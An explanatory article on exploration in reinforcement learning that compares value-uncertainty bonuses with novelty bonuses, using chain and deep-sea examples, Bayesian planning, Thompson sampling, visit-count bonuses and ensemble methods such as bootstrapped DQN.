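# Exploration in deep reinforcement learning: bonuses from value uncertainty and bonuses from novelty

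## What is an exploration bonus, and why is acting at random not enough?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error rather than by being shown the right actions. It acts, occasionally receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent's choices therefore determine what data it gets. If it always takes the action that has earned the most reward so far, it may never discover a better one, but if it keeps trying other actions, it gives up reward it could have had. This is called the exploration–exploitation dilemma.

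An exploration bonus is a quantity the designer adds to the agent's rewards, or to its estimates of what actions are worth, to make poorly understood actions more attractive. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience. In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks hold what the agent has learned, most bonuses are based on either how uncertain the agent is about the reward an action will bring or how unfamiliar its observations are.

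### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′, and the probabilities of r and s′ depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Many tasks come in episodes, such as single games, after which the agent starts again. Its aim is to maximise the discounted sum of rewards,

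r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward that the task itself gives is the extrinsic reward.

The central quantity is the action value, or Q-value: Q(s, a) is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Action values obey the Bellman equation,

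Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the next state and E averages over whatever randomness the environment contains. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing to do next. An agent that knew Q could simply take the action with the highest value in every state, which is the greedy policy.

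Of course it does not know Q. Temporal-difference learning starts from a guess and turns the Bellman equation into a correction. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, which contains one real reward, and moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

So a reward first changes the value of the action just before it, then the value of the action before that, and so on.

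There are too many possible images for a table with one entry per state and action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). Its input was the last four screens of an Atari game, and its output was one value per joystick action. They trained it to reduce the squared temporal-difference error on random batches from a memory of the last million steps, so each step could be used in many updates. Of the seven games tested, DQN beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

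Mnih and colleagues used epsilon-greedy exploration, one of the simplest methods. The agent takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then kept it at 0.1. Methods that disturb the greedy choice with noise are called dithering.

### A chain of twenty states

Consider an environment that is a chain of N states. Every episode starts in the first state, and the agent chooses between two actions in each state. The correct action moves the agent on, while the other ends the episode. The correct action varies from state to state without a pattern, so repeating the same action does not help. The agent's only reward is 1, which it receives after N correct actions in a row.

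Suppose that all estimated values start at zero. Until the agent first reaches the reward, every correction is also zero, so both buttons stay tied in every state. Epsilon-greedy therefore chooses between them at random, whatever the value of ε. The agent reaches the reward with probability (1/2)^N per episode, so its first reward takes 2^N episodes on average. This number doubles with each added state and is about 1.05 million for N = 20.

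Suppose every correct move also earns a reward of 0.01, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent soon presses the correct button in the first state, and its estimate for that button rises above zero while the other estimate stays the same. The greedy action in that state is correct from then on, so when the agent reaches the second state, it has to guess only that state's button. With ties broken at random and no further noise, it gets through all twenty states in 21 episodes on average. With an ε of 0.1, it gets one known move in twenty wrong, and the average rises but stays below 60 episodes.

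These two cases illustrate sparse and dense rewards, terms the literature uses rather loosely. Rewards are sparse when random behaviour almost never meets them, and dense when it meets them often. By this definition, delayed rewards need not be sparse. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, analysed the same two cases using the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively before random play is good enough to judge the rest. The number of samples their simple learning algorithm needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon. The effective horizon is about as long as the whole episode when only one sequence of actions is rewarded, but hardly depends on episode length when every correct action is rewarded. It stayed short when they delayed all the dense rewards until the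 end of the episode, because a random run that gets further still ends with a larger reward.

Dense rewards can also mislead the agent. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a small grid where the agent must walk from a start to a goal 13 steps away. If only the goal gives a reward, the number of episodes that epsilon-greedy needs is exponential in the length of the path. Small rewards every B steps along the path reduce the exponent to B. But if similar rewards lead into a far corner, the agent learns to follow them, gets stuck there, and again needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal.

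Acting at random is quite often enough. Laidlaw and colleagues computed exact values for 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks. In 104 of them, an agent would act optimally by always picking the action that would be best if all later moves were random. PPO, a popular algorithm that also explores by randomising its actions, solved 80 of those 104 tasks and only 15 of the other 51. They had to cut the tasks to between 10 and 200 steps, which probably makes random exploration look more effective than it would be in full games. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) suggest that acting at random works on Atari because in many of the games small rewards always lie on the way to the best policy. They add that a small reward for dying would make this kind of exploration hopeless.

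### Deep exploration

The standard test for the hard case is the "deep sea" problem, a relative of the chain, from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017). The agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it goes. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure with a reward of 1 or a bomb with a reward of −1, with equal odds. The agent reaches the chest only by moving right N times in a row, and each move right reduces its reward by 0.01/N.

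The small penalty for moving right makes this problem harder than the chain. Once the agent has learned in some cell that moving right is penalized and moving left is not, its greedy action there is left. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 then goes right only one time in twenty, so the agent is less likely to reach the chest than if it acted purely at random. Even acting purely at random needs 2^N episodes, which for N = 50 is about 1.1 quadrillion. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a plain actor-critic agent, which trains a policy and a value estimate side by side, could not solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 episodes.

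Even an agent that takes a costly action whenever that action will immediately teach it something, and only then, never gets near the chest. Once it has found out which button means "right" in the first cell, pressing that button again costs money and yields no immediate new information, so the agent stops pressing it. Solving the problem requires deep exploration, which means taking several coordinated steps, none of them rewarding or informative in itself, to reach a place where there is something to learn.

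Osband and colleagues describe two agents that explore more efficiently. The first is optimistic. It assumes that the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise, and it finds the best policy within N episodes. The second uses posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. Before each episode it draws one plausible hypothesis from its beliefs, and it acts on that hypothesis until the episode ends. This takes about 2N episodes because it draws the "treasure" hypothesis only half the time. For N = 20, the first agent needs at most 20 episodes and the second about 40, compared with about a million for acting at random. Both agents already know the layout of the grid and the two things the chest might contain, though, so they only have to learn what the buttons do and what is in the chest.

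### Two kinds of uncertainty

For exploration, it matters which kind of uncertainty these beliefs express. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while they can't know the result of the flip until the coin lands. More experience reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment itself.

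A single object can involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) gives the example of a biased coin whose bias the agent has to learn. After many flips, the agent knows the bias almost exactly, but the next flip is as random as ever. Only the epistemic uncertainty, here about the bias, is useful for exploration, because it is the only kind that more flips can reduce.

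Value uncertainty means epistemic uncertainty about an action's value, not variability in its returns. Suppose an agent has tried one action ten thousand times, and it has given a reward of 0 half the time and 100 the other half. Its returns vary widely, but the agent knows that its value is very close to 50. Suppose the agent has tried a second action only twice, and it gave a reward of 45 both times. This action looks steady, but the agent has learned little about its value from two trials, and it could well be the better one. The second action therefore has the higher value uncertainty and is the one to explore.

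### Where the bonus goes

A designer can insert a bonus at two points in the machinery. A reward bonus enters during learning: the agent computes an extra reward for itself, an intrinsic reward, and trains its values on the sum

r + β b(s, a)

where b is the bonus and β sets its weight. A value bonus enters only when the agent chooses. It leaves the learned values alone and picks the action with the largest

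Q(s, a) + b(s, a)

The advantage of a reward bonus is that the Bellman equation carries it back to earlier states. If the seventh state of the chain is new and gives a bonus, the values of the six moves leading to it also rise, and the agent heads there on purpose, which is deep exploration. The weakness, as Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) point out in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, is that the agent can receive the bonus for an action in a state only after taking that action there. Suppose the agent reaches a new state of the chain and presses the wrong button first. The bonus raises that button's value above the untried button's value of zero, so the greedy choice in that state is the wrong button until the bonus wears off.

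A value bonus avoids this problem because it can be large for an action the agent has never taken. But if b measures only how unfamiliar the current state and action are, the agent again looks only one step ahead. For deep exploration, the bonus must also reflect uncertainty about later states. Wahab and colleagues suspect that complications like this are why most practitioners still use epsilon-greedy.

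### Two families and a rule

In their survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021) sort most methods into two groups. Uncertainty-oriented methods quantify what the agent does not know, above all about its action values, for instance by measuring how much an ensemble of value networks disagrees. Methods based on intrinsic motivation reward the agent for something unrelated to the task's own reward, most often novelty. A novelty bonus is larger for observations unlike those already seen, and one common version, random network distillation, measures novelty by a network's prediction errors. Novelty is usually added to the reward, while value uncertainty more often directly affects which action the agent chooses, but either can be used in either way.

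A common rule is that value uncertainty suffices when rewards are dense, but novelty is needed when they are sparse. Hao and colleagues come close to this rule in summarizing their comparison. They report that uncertainty-oriented methods improve exploration in most environments, while intrinsic motivation helps a great deal when rewards are sparse and delayed but can hurt in conventional tasks by pulling the agent away from the original objective.

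The two chains show why someone might believe the rule. In the dense chain, every reward corrects a value estimate, so value uncertainty soon fades for clearly poor actions and persists for those that may still turn out to be better. A novelty bonus there would send the agent to new states even if they were worthless. In the sparse chain, the agent has seen only rewards of zero. A value network fitted to those zeros may well predict zero everywhere, and several such networks may agree, which leaves no uncertainty to guide exploration. But the seventh state is new on the first visit whatever its reward, so a novelty bonus for reaching it makes the sparse chain dense, as the 0.01 for a correct move does.

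Still, the two agents that found the chest in the deep sea had never seen a treasure either. They found it because they began with beliefs about how valuable its contents might be. The rule therefore depends on whether a deep network can represent such beliefs about rewards it has never observed.

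## How do both kinds of bonus follow from Bayesian reasoning?

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis about its environment and updates these probabilities as data come in. The probabilities before any data are the prior, and the updated ones are the posterior. An agent that could do this updating exactly and plan ahead with the results would explore as well as its prior allows, without a bonus. Both kinds of bonus substitute for part of that calculation and require less computation.

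### Planning with beliefs

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers. It knows that the first pays 0.55 every time. The second pays either 1 or 0, and the agent considers every probability of a 1 equally likely. The second lever therefore pays 0.5 on average, so with one pull left the agent should choose the first. With two pulls left, it should start with the second. If that pays 1, the agent's estimate of the probability rises to 2/3 and it pulls the same lever again. If it pays 0, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to the first lever. The expected total is

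0.5 + ½ · 2/3 + ½ · 0.55 ≈ 1.108

compared with 1.10 for pulling the first lever twice. With three pulls left, the advantage of starting with the second lever grows from 0.008 to 0.075, because the agent has longer to use what it learns.

This agent explores because it plans for what it will do after each possible result. To plan like this in general, an agent must treat its own beliefs as part of the state. The idea comes from control engineering. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum described dual control, in which a controller has to steer a system and experiment with it at the same time, much as someone driving an unfamiliar car tries out the brakes on the way. In reinforcement learning the problem goes by the name of the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, write its Bellman equation as

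Vₕ(b, s) = max [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | b, s, a) Vₕ₋₁(b′, s′) ]

where b is the agent's belief, h is the number of steps left, the maximum runs over the actions a and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The new element is b′, the belief that the agent will hold once it has seen the move to s′. In a small environment the belief can be a table of counts, which records how often each action in each state has led to each next state, plus some starting counts that express the prior. The predicted probability of a next state is its share of the counts, and learning from a step means adding 1 to one entry.

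*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates such planning with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a guaranteed reward of 21, while crawling to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but in 10% of cases the bush is better. If the caterpillar gives later rewards enough weight, it should check the bush, because it can stay if it finds food and return to the weed for good if it doesn't. Otherwise it should keep eating the weed, even though it will never learn whether the bush is better. A Bayes-optimal agent, which acts optimally given its beliefs, may therefore never discover the best policy.

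There are usually too many possible futures for the agent to plan over. With 10 states and 4 actions, each step has up to 40 combinations of action and next state, so a ten-step plan has to cover about 10 quadrillion sequences. Some of these lead to the same counts, but *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the number of distinct beliefs still grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Storing the results helps little, since an agent that keeps learning may never hold the same belief twice. Bandit problems, which have a single state and several actions with unknown rewards, like the two levers, are an exception. John Gittins found an exact solution for them that gives each action its own index. For larger problems, an agent can simulate a sample of the possible futures. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*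 (2012) proves that one such search converges to the Bayes-optimal policy, but only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

Planning as if the agent's beliefs would never change takes much less computation. The agent averages all the environments it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, and finds the best policy for this average environment. It still updates its beliefs after each real step, but its plans ignore future updates. With the two levers, such an agent always chooses the one that gives 0.55, however many pulls it has left. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, treat the exploration bonus as compensation for leaving future updates out of the plan.

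### Acting on uncertainty about values

The oldest shortcut dates from 1933, when William R. Thompson considered two medical treatments with unknown cure rates and proposed giving each treatment with the probability that it is the better one. Say treatment A has cured all eight patients who received it, and nobody has tried treatment B. If every cure rate was equally likely at the start, A now has a 90% probability of being better, so the next patient has a 10% chance of receiving B. In the simplest form of Thompson sampling, the doctor draws one plausible cure rate for each treatment from the posterior and chooses the treatment with the higher draw, which produces these probabilities without having to calculate them.

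Thompson's problem has only one state. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) extended the idea to problems with many states. Ordinary Q-learning stores a single estimate of each action's value in each state, while the Bayesian version stores a probability distribution over that value. Updating the distribution is hard because the agent never observes an action value directly, only a reward and the next state, whose value is itself uncertain. The paper's simpler update largely ignored the uncertainty about the next state, so the distributions narrowed too early and the agent could settle on poor actions. A more cautious update averaged over the possible values of the next state, but it required numerical integration at every step.

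They compared two ways of choosing an action from these distributions. One was to draw a value for each action and take the highest, as in Thompson sampling. Its drawback is that it considers how likely an action is to be the best, but not how much better it might be. The other was to calculate what the information would be worth. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, use the same calculation. Call the action with the highest expected value a₁ and the runner-up a₂. If the agent learned that the true value of action a is x, its gain would be

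- x − E[Q(s, a₁)], if a is not a₁ and x is higher than E[Q(s, a₁)]
- E[Q(s, a₂)] − x, if a is a₁ and x is lower than E[Q(s, a₂)]
- 0 in all other cases

The value of perfect information, VPI(s, a), is this gain averaged over everything the agent believes x might be:

VPI(s, a) = ∫ Gain(x) p(x) dx

where p(x) is the probability density of x. The agent takes the action with the largest

E[Q(s, a)] + VPI(s, a)

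VPI is thus a value bonus, and it is positive only if learning the value could change which action the agent chooses. Suppose a₁ is worth exactly 50 and a₂ is equally likely to be worth anything from 42 to 48. The agent is uncertain about a₂, but no value in that range would make it switch, so the bonus is 0. If the range is 30 to 60, the expected value is still 45, but a₂ now has a one-in-three chance of being better and its bonus is 1.7. Its expected value plus bonus is 46.7, so the agent still chooses a₁. If the range is 15 to 75, the bonus is 5.2, the sum is 50.2, and the agent tries a₂.

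The calculation overestimates the benefit of one try, since a single try does not reveal an action's exact value. It can also miss benefits, because it considers one action at a time. Suppose a₁ is worth between 48 and 52 and a₂ between 45 and 49. Learning either value alone would not change the choice, so both bonuses are 0, even though a₂ could be better. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that their agent might stop trying some actions altogether, so they could not guarantee that it finds the best policy.

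They tested the methods on three small problems, with ten runs each. In a maze with 264 states, where the agent had to collect flags before reaching the goal, the agent using VPI and the cautious update collected a total reward of 818 in the first 20,000 steps. An agent that chose at random but favoured actions with higher estimated values collected 195, and one that drew values from its distributions collected 128. In the next 20,000 steps, the agent that favoured higher estimates collected 1,024 to VPI's 1,100, so VPI's advantage over it was mostly speed. On a short chain, an older method that passed an exploration bonus back from state to state beat all the Bayesian agents. These results favour VPI over sampling, but the sampling agent was handicapped because it drew new values at every step.

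Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, removed that limitation. The agent keeps a posterior over complete models of the environment, covering the transition probabilities and rewards of every state and action. Using posterior sampling, it draws a new model only at the start of each trial. Strens argued that keeping the same hypothesis for many steps makes exploration consistent, as when a person tests one idea with a coherent series of actions before moving on to another.

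In the deep sea problem, once an agent knows what the buttons do, it needs two episodes on average to reach the chest if it keeps each hypothesis for a whole episode. If it draws a new hypothesis before every move, it reaches the chest only when it draws "treasure" N times in a row, which takes about a million episodes when N = 20.

In 2013 Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy gave this method a guarantee in terms of regret, the reward that an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. They proved that its expected regret after T steps grows no faster than about

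τS√(AT)

where τ is the length of an episode, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is an average over environments drawn from the agent's prior, so it offers no protection against a prior that rules out the truth. Bootstrapped DQN later carried the same idea over to neural networks.

Posterior sampling only approximates planning with beliefs. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) describes it as replacing the ideal policy with the best policy for one sampled environment. That policy treats the sampled environment as fully known, so the agent has no reason to take a step just to gain information. For example, suppose one of a hundred closed doors hides a prize, and a sign names the right door but takes a step to read. Every environment the agent can sample already specifies a door, so it never reads the sign.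 If it opens one door per episode, it needs about 50 episodes on average to find the prize. The Bayes-adaptive agent reads the sign in the first episode and goes straight to the prize.

### Rewarding information whatever its use

The other line of descent starts from the information itself. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure of how much one should expect to learn from an experiment, whatever one plans to do with the answer. It uses entropy, written H, which measures how spread out a set of beliefs is. If θ is the unknown quantity and y is the result of the experiment, the expected information gain is

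I(θ; y) = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | y) ]

or the entropy of the beliefs now minus their expected entropy after the result. Statisticians also call this quantity mutual information. It is symmetric, as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) point out in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, so it also equals

H(y) − E[ H(y | θ) ]

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ, which is the aleatoric part. Their difference is the epistemic part. If the agent flips a coin it knows to be fair, the result has one bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric, so the expected information gain is zero. If the agent knows nothing about the coin's bias, the first flip also has one bit of uncertainty, but on average only 0.72 bits are aleatoric, so the agent expects to gain 0.28 bits of information about the bias.

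In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber gave reinforcement learning agents a similar incentive, which he called curiosity. Alongside its policy, the agent trains a model that predicts its observations, and it receives an intrinsic reward when the predictions improve. It receives none for observations it already predicts well or, in principle, for pure noise, since training can't improve predictions of noise. VIME, a deep-learning method, later used a neural network to estimate how much an agent learns from each step.

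Expected information gain and VPI can disagree. In the earlier example, one action is worth between 42 and 48 and the alternative is worth exactly 50. Learning whether the first action's value lies in the upper or lower half of its range yields one bit, and it would still yield one bit if the range were 15 to 75. The two discoveries score the same on Lindley's measure, but only the one in the wider range could change what the agent does.

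Lidayan and colleagues use the Bayes-adaptive process to define the value of information as the increase in the return that an optimal agent can expect from its current state because of what it has learned since the start. By this definition, watching television can teach an agent a lot and still have zero value. Finding that part of a maze is empty has positive value, because it leaves the agent a smaller area to search. In their account, bonuses for novelty, prediction error and information gain help because common learning algorithms ignore this value, but a bonus misleads the agent when it does not track the value.

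The maze suggests another reason why the rule about sparse rewards might hold. If a single reward is hidden, it could be in almost any place the agent hasn't visited, so learning about places is nearly the same as learning about values. Seeking information for its own sake makes the most sense when the agent hasn't been told what the reward will be. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020) studies this setting, called reward-free exploration. The agent must gather enough data to do well on whatever rewards it is given later, so almost any fact about the environment might matter.

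### What visit counts measure

In a small environment, an agent can simply count how often it has taken each action in each state. These counts connect the two lines. Consider an action that earns 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and assume that every probability was equally likely at the start. If n trials have brought equally many successes and failures, the standard deviation of the posterior is

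0.5 / √(n + 3)

This is value uncertainty in its simplest form. The expected information gain from the next trial also depends only on n:

| Trials so far | Posterior standard deviation | Expected information gain from the next trial (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.007 |

A count therefore stands in for both quantities. For large n, the standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/√n and the information gain in proportion to 1/n. The two best-known count bonuses fall at the same rates.

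Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed the slower one. Their agent estimates rewards and transition probabilities from its experience and then solves

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β / √n(s, a)

where R and P are the estimates and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. For actions it has never taken, it assumes the highest value possible. Like other reward bonuses, this one carries back to earlier states. But because the agent plans with a table of every state and action, an untried action looks attractive even before the agent has taken it.

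The rate 1/√n comes from statistics. The average of n independent samples typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so with a large enough β the bonus covers the error and the agent almost never underestimates an action. Strehl and Littman derive their guarantee from this optimism. At any moment, either the agent's policy is nearly optimal or it has a good chance of soon reaching a state and action that it has rarely tried. The second case can occur only a limited number of times before the agent has tried everything often enough. With high probability, the policy is therefore within ε of optimal at all but about

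S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Researchers call such a guarantee PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct". It holds in every finite environment, but the number is enormous. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it comes to 400 billion steps. The best lower bound that they cite, on what any algorithm must need in the worst case, comes to about 4,000. So the guarantee shows that the cost doesn't explode exponentially, but it says little about how fast the agent learns in practice.

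Kolter and Ng proposed the bonus

β / (1 + n(s, a))

where n includes the starting counts from the prior. They wanted to match the Bayes-optimal agent, which is an easier target than the best policy for the true environment. One more observation changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, so this is also roughly the rate at which the benefit of further learning shrinks. A bonus that falls at the same rate is enough to cover that benefit. Their agent comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy at all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps, again without constants and logarithms, where H is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. With the same 10 states and 4 actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 4 billion, a hundredth of the other figure.

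Kolter and Ng prove that no bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n can be PAC-MDP. An example with two levers shows why. The first pays 1 with a probability of 3/4, and the second pays a known amount slightly below 0.75. After 100 pulls, the first lever's average is typically off by about 0.043. With β = 1, a bonus of 1/√n is then 0.1, which is enough to offset a typical error, while 1/(1 + n) is only 0.0099. With the smaller bonus, an unlucky run can therefore make the first lever look worse than the second. The agent then switches and never goes back, because it collects no more data on the first lever. A larger β only postpones the problem. For any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, Kolter and Ng construct a pair of levers on which this happens with a probability of at least 15%. The loss per pull is small, because the levers pay almost the same, and the Bayes-optimal agent can make the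 same mistake.

| Bonus | What the agent comes close to | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| β/√n | the best policy for the true environment | it explores for a very long time |
| β/(1 + n) | the Bayes-optimal policy for its prior | it may settle for good on a slightly worse action |

The agent with the faster-shrinking bonus earned more reward in a simulation on a chain of five states, averaged over 500 runs. Kolter and Ng tuned β to 2.5 for both methods, although their theorem requires 72 on this chain. They also found that a strong but wrong prior made their agent perform worse. The prior's starting counts make the agent behave as if it had already gathered a lot of data, so the bonus is reduced while the predictions are still poor. The chain is tiny, and they did not present the simulation as a rigorous comparison.

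A bonus proportional to 1/n can make an agent explore more or less than one proportional to 1/√n, depending on what the agent weighs the bonus against. Kolter and Ng call their 1/n agent the greedier one, because known rewards sooner outweigh a bonus that shrinks faster. *Fast active learning for pure exploration* also uses a bonus proportional to 1/n, as an upper bound on the error in the estimated transition probabilities, and calls it the more exploratory choice. In reward-free exploration, the agent weighs bonuses only against one another. Under 1/n, an action taken once has four times the bonus of one taken four times, compared with twice under 1/√n, so the agent moves on sooner to what it knows least.

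Both bonuses treat each combination of state and action separately, so they ignore anything the agent knows about how the combinations are related. Sorg and colleagues therefore calculate the bonus from the posterior, as a weighted sum of its standard deviations for rewards and for transition probabilities. With an unstructured prior, the transition part is at most 1/√(n + 1), so they recover Strehl and Littman's bonus almost exactly. With a better prior, the two bonuses differ. If the agent knows that its environment is deterministic, it learns what an action does from one try and the posterior bonus drops to zero, while 1/√n would keep drawing the agent back. On the sparse chain of twenty states, such an agent rules out one wrong button with every failed episode, so with a large enough bonus it finds the reward by the 21st episode, even though every reward before that is zero. One observation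 can also reduce the bonus for states the agent has never visited, which is impossible with separate counts.

Deep reinforcement learning needs this kind of generalisation. An agent playing Atari games seldom sees the same four screens twice, so most of its counts would stay at 0 or 1 and nearly everything would look equally new. One replacement is pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen something similar. A deep agent that relies on value uncertainty also has to work out how far its experience in one state applies to another, which it cannot do from a table of counts.

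## How does an agent estimate its uncertainty about values and act on it?

A deep network has too many weights for exact Bayesian updating, but an agent can explore without the full posterior. Posterior sampling only requires drawing one plausible set of action values before each episode, while optimism requires only the average and some measure of the spread of each action's value. Most deep methods obtain these by fitting the values several times, with slight differences each time.

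### Adding noise to the rewards

*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) proposed randomised least-squares value iteration, which randomises the agent's values instead of its actions. Each action value is a weighted sum of fixed features, so the agent learns the values by fitting the weights with linear regression. It draws its weights from the posterior of that regression.

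Osband and colleagues later described a version that needs no formula for the posterior. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It adds random Gaussian noise to the reward of every step it has stored.
2. It draws a random starting guess for the weights from its prior.
3. It fits the values for an agent with one step left, uses those to fit the values for two steps left, and so on. Each fit penalises weights that stray far from the starting guess.
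4. It takes the greedy action under the final values until the episode ends.

For a single linear regression with Gaussian noise, weights fitted this way are exact samples from the posterior. For a chain of regressions, they are only approximate samples, but the method works for any model that can be trained on noisy data, including a neural network.

The noise matters most where data are scarce. In a table with one entry per state and action, the fitted value varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of

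√( v / (n + v/λ) )

if the next state's value stays fixed. Here v is the variance of the added noise, λ is the variance of the prior and n is the number of tries. With v = λ = 1, this is 1 before the first try, 0.71 after one try and 0.1 after 99. The noise therefore fades at the same 1/√n rate as Strehl and Littman's count bonus.

Osband and colleagues use a small example to explain why this leads to deep exploration. An agent has tried every action in four states very many times, except for one action in state 4, which it has tried once. The noise averages out for the other actions, but the estimated value of this one still varies a lot between draws. The values of actions that lead to state 4 depend on it, so they vary too, as do the values of actions leading to those. In some episodes the draw is high, and the agent heads for state 4 from several steps away. This works only if the agent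 reuses the same noise in every regression of the chain, because with fresh noise each time, high and low draws would partly cancel out as values are passed back to earlier states.

They also proved a regret bound for the version with a table. Leaving out logarithms, the expected regret after T steps grows no faster than

H√(SAT)

where H is the length of an episode and S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. The earlier bound for posterior sampling over whole models grew in proportion to S instead of √S. When there are many states, the agent can act nearly optimally before it has enough data to estimate all the transition probabilities, since it only has to learn values. Like the earlier bound, this one is an average over environments drawn from a prior. It also assumes that the agent's initial guess for every value is H, the highest return possible, so this agent expects a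 lot of reward before it has seen any.

### Several heads in one network

An agent can train K networks side by side, each on its own altered version of the data, and pick one at random to follow in each episode. This avoids refitting a deep network before every episode, which would take far too long. Bootstrapped DQN (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) saves computation by sharing most of the network. The lower layers process the screen once, and K separate output branches, called heads, each estimate the value of every action.

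The heads can differ because they start from different random weights and learn from different samples of the data. In the simplest scheme, whenever the agent stores a step, it flips a coin for each head to decide whether that head will train on it. This is a form of the statistical bootstrap, which estimates how far a result might be off by recomputing it on resampled data. Suppose an action has earned 0 once and 10 once. A head trained on only the first reward estimates 0, one trained on only the second estimates 10, and one trained on both estimates 5. After a thousand tries, every head has trained on about five hundred rewards, and their estimates are almost the same.

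Each head also computes its own temporal-difference targets. Suppose two heads value the next state at 2 and 6, and the step there earns no reward. Without discounting, if each head learns from its own estimate, they will also value the current action at 2 and 6, preserving their disagreement. If both learned from the average, they would value the action at 4, and their estimates would no longer show that it leads to a state of uncertain value.

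At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows its greedy policy until the episode ends. The chosen head corresponds to the single hypothesis drawn in posterior sampling.

In practice, resampling mattered less to bootstrapped DQN than the name suggests. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (Chen, Sidor and colleagues, 2017) points out that the method did best on Atari when all heads trained on the same data and differed only in their starting weights. Disagreement among those heads shows where the data have not yet overridden the starting weights, which is a looser notion of uncertainty than a posterior.

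Training every member of an ensemble at every step can take a lot of computation. Wahab and colleagues instead update one randomly initialised member per step alongside the main network, so their method needs only about twice the computation of Double DQN, a common variant of DQN, whatever the size of the ensemble.

### Sampling a head or adding the spread

Suppose four heads value two actions as follows:

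| | Action A | Action B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | A |
| Head 2 | 5.1 | 7.0 | B |
| Head 3 | 4.9 | 4.0 | A |
| Head 4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | B |
| Mean | 5.00 | 4.88 | A |
| Standard deviation | 0.07 | 1.52 | |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 5.07 | 6.39 | B |

An agent that chooses the action with the highest mean picks A. An agent that uses posterior sampling picks B half the time, because two of the four heads give B the higher value. An optimistic agent adds the standard deviation to the mean and always picks B, because the sum is about 6.4 for B and 5.1 for A.

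Chen and colleagues built the optimistic version. Their agent has ten heads and takes the action with the largest

mean + λ × standard deviation

where λ here sets the degree of optimism. This is a value bonus. They used λ = 0.1, which is rather cautious. In the example, it gives B 5.03 and A 5.01, so B still wins, but only just.

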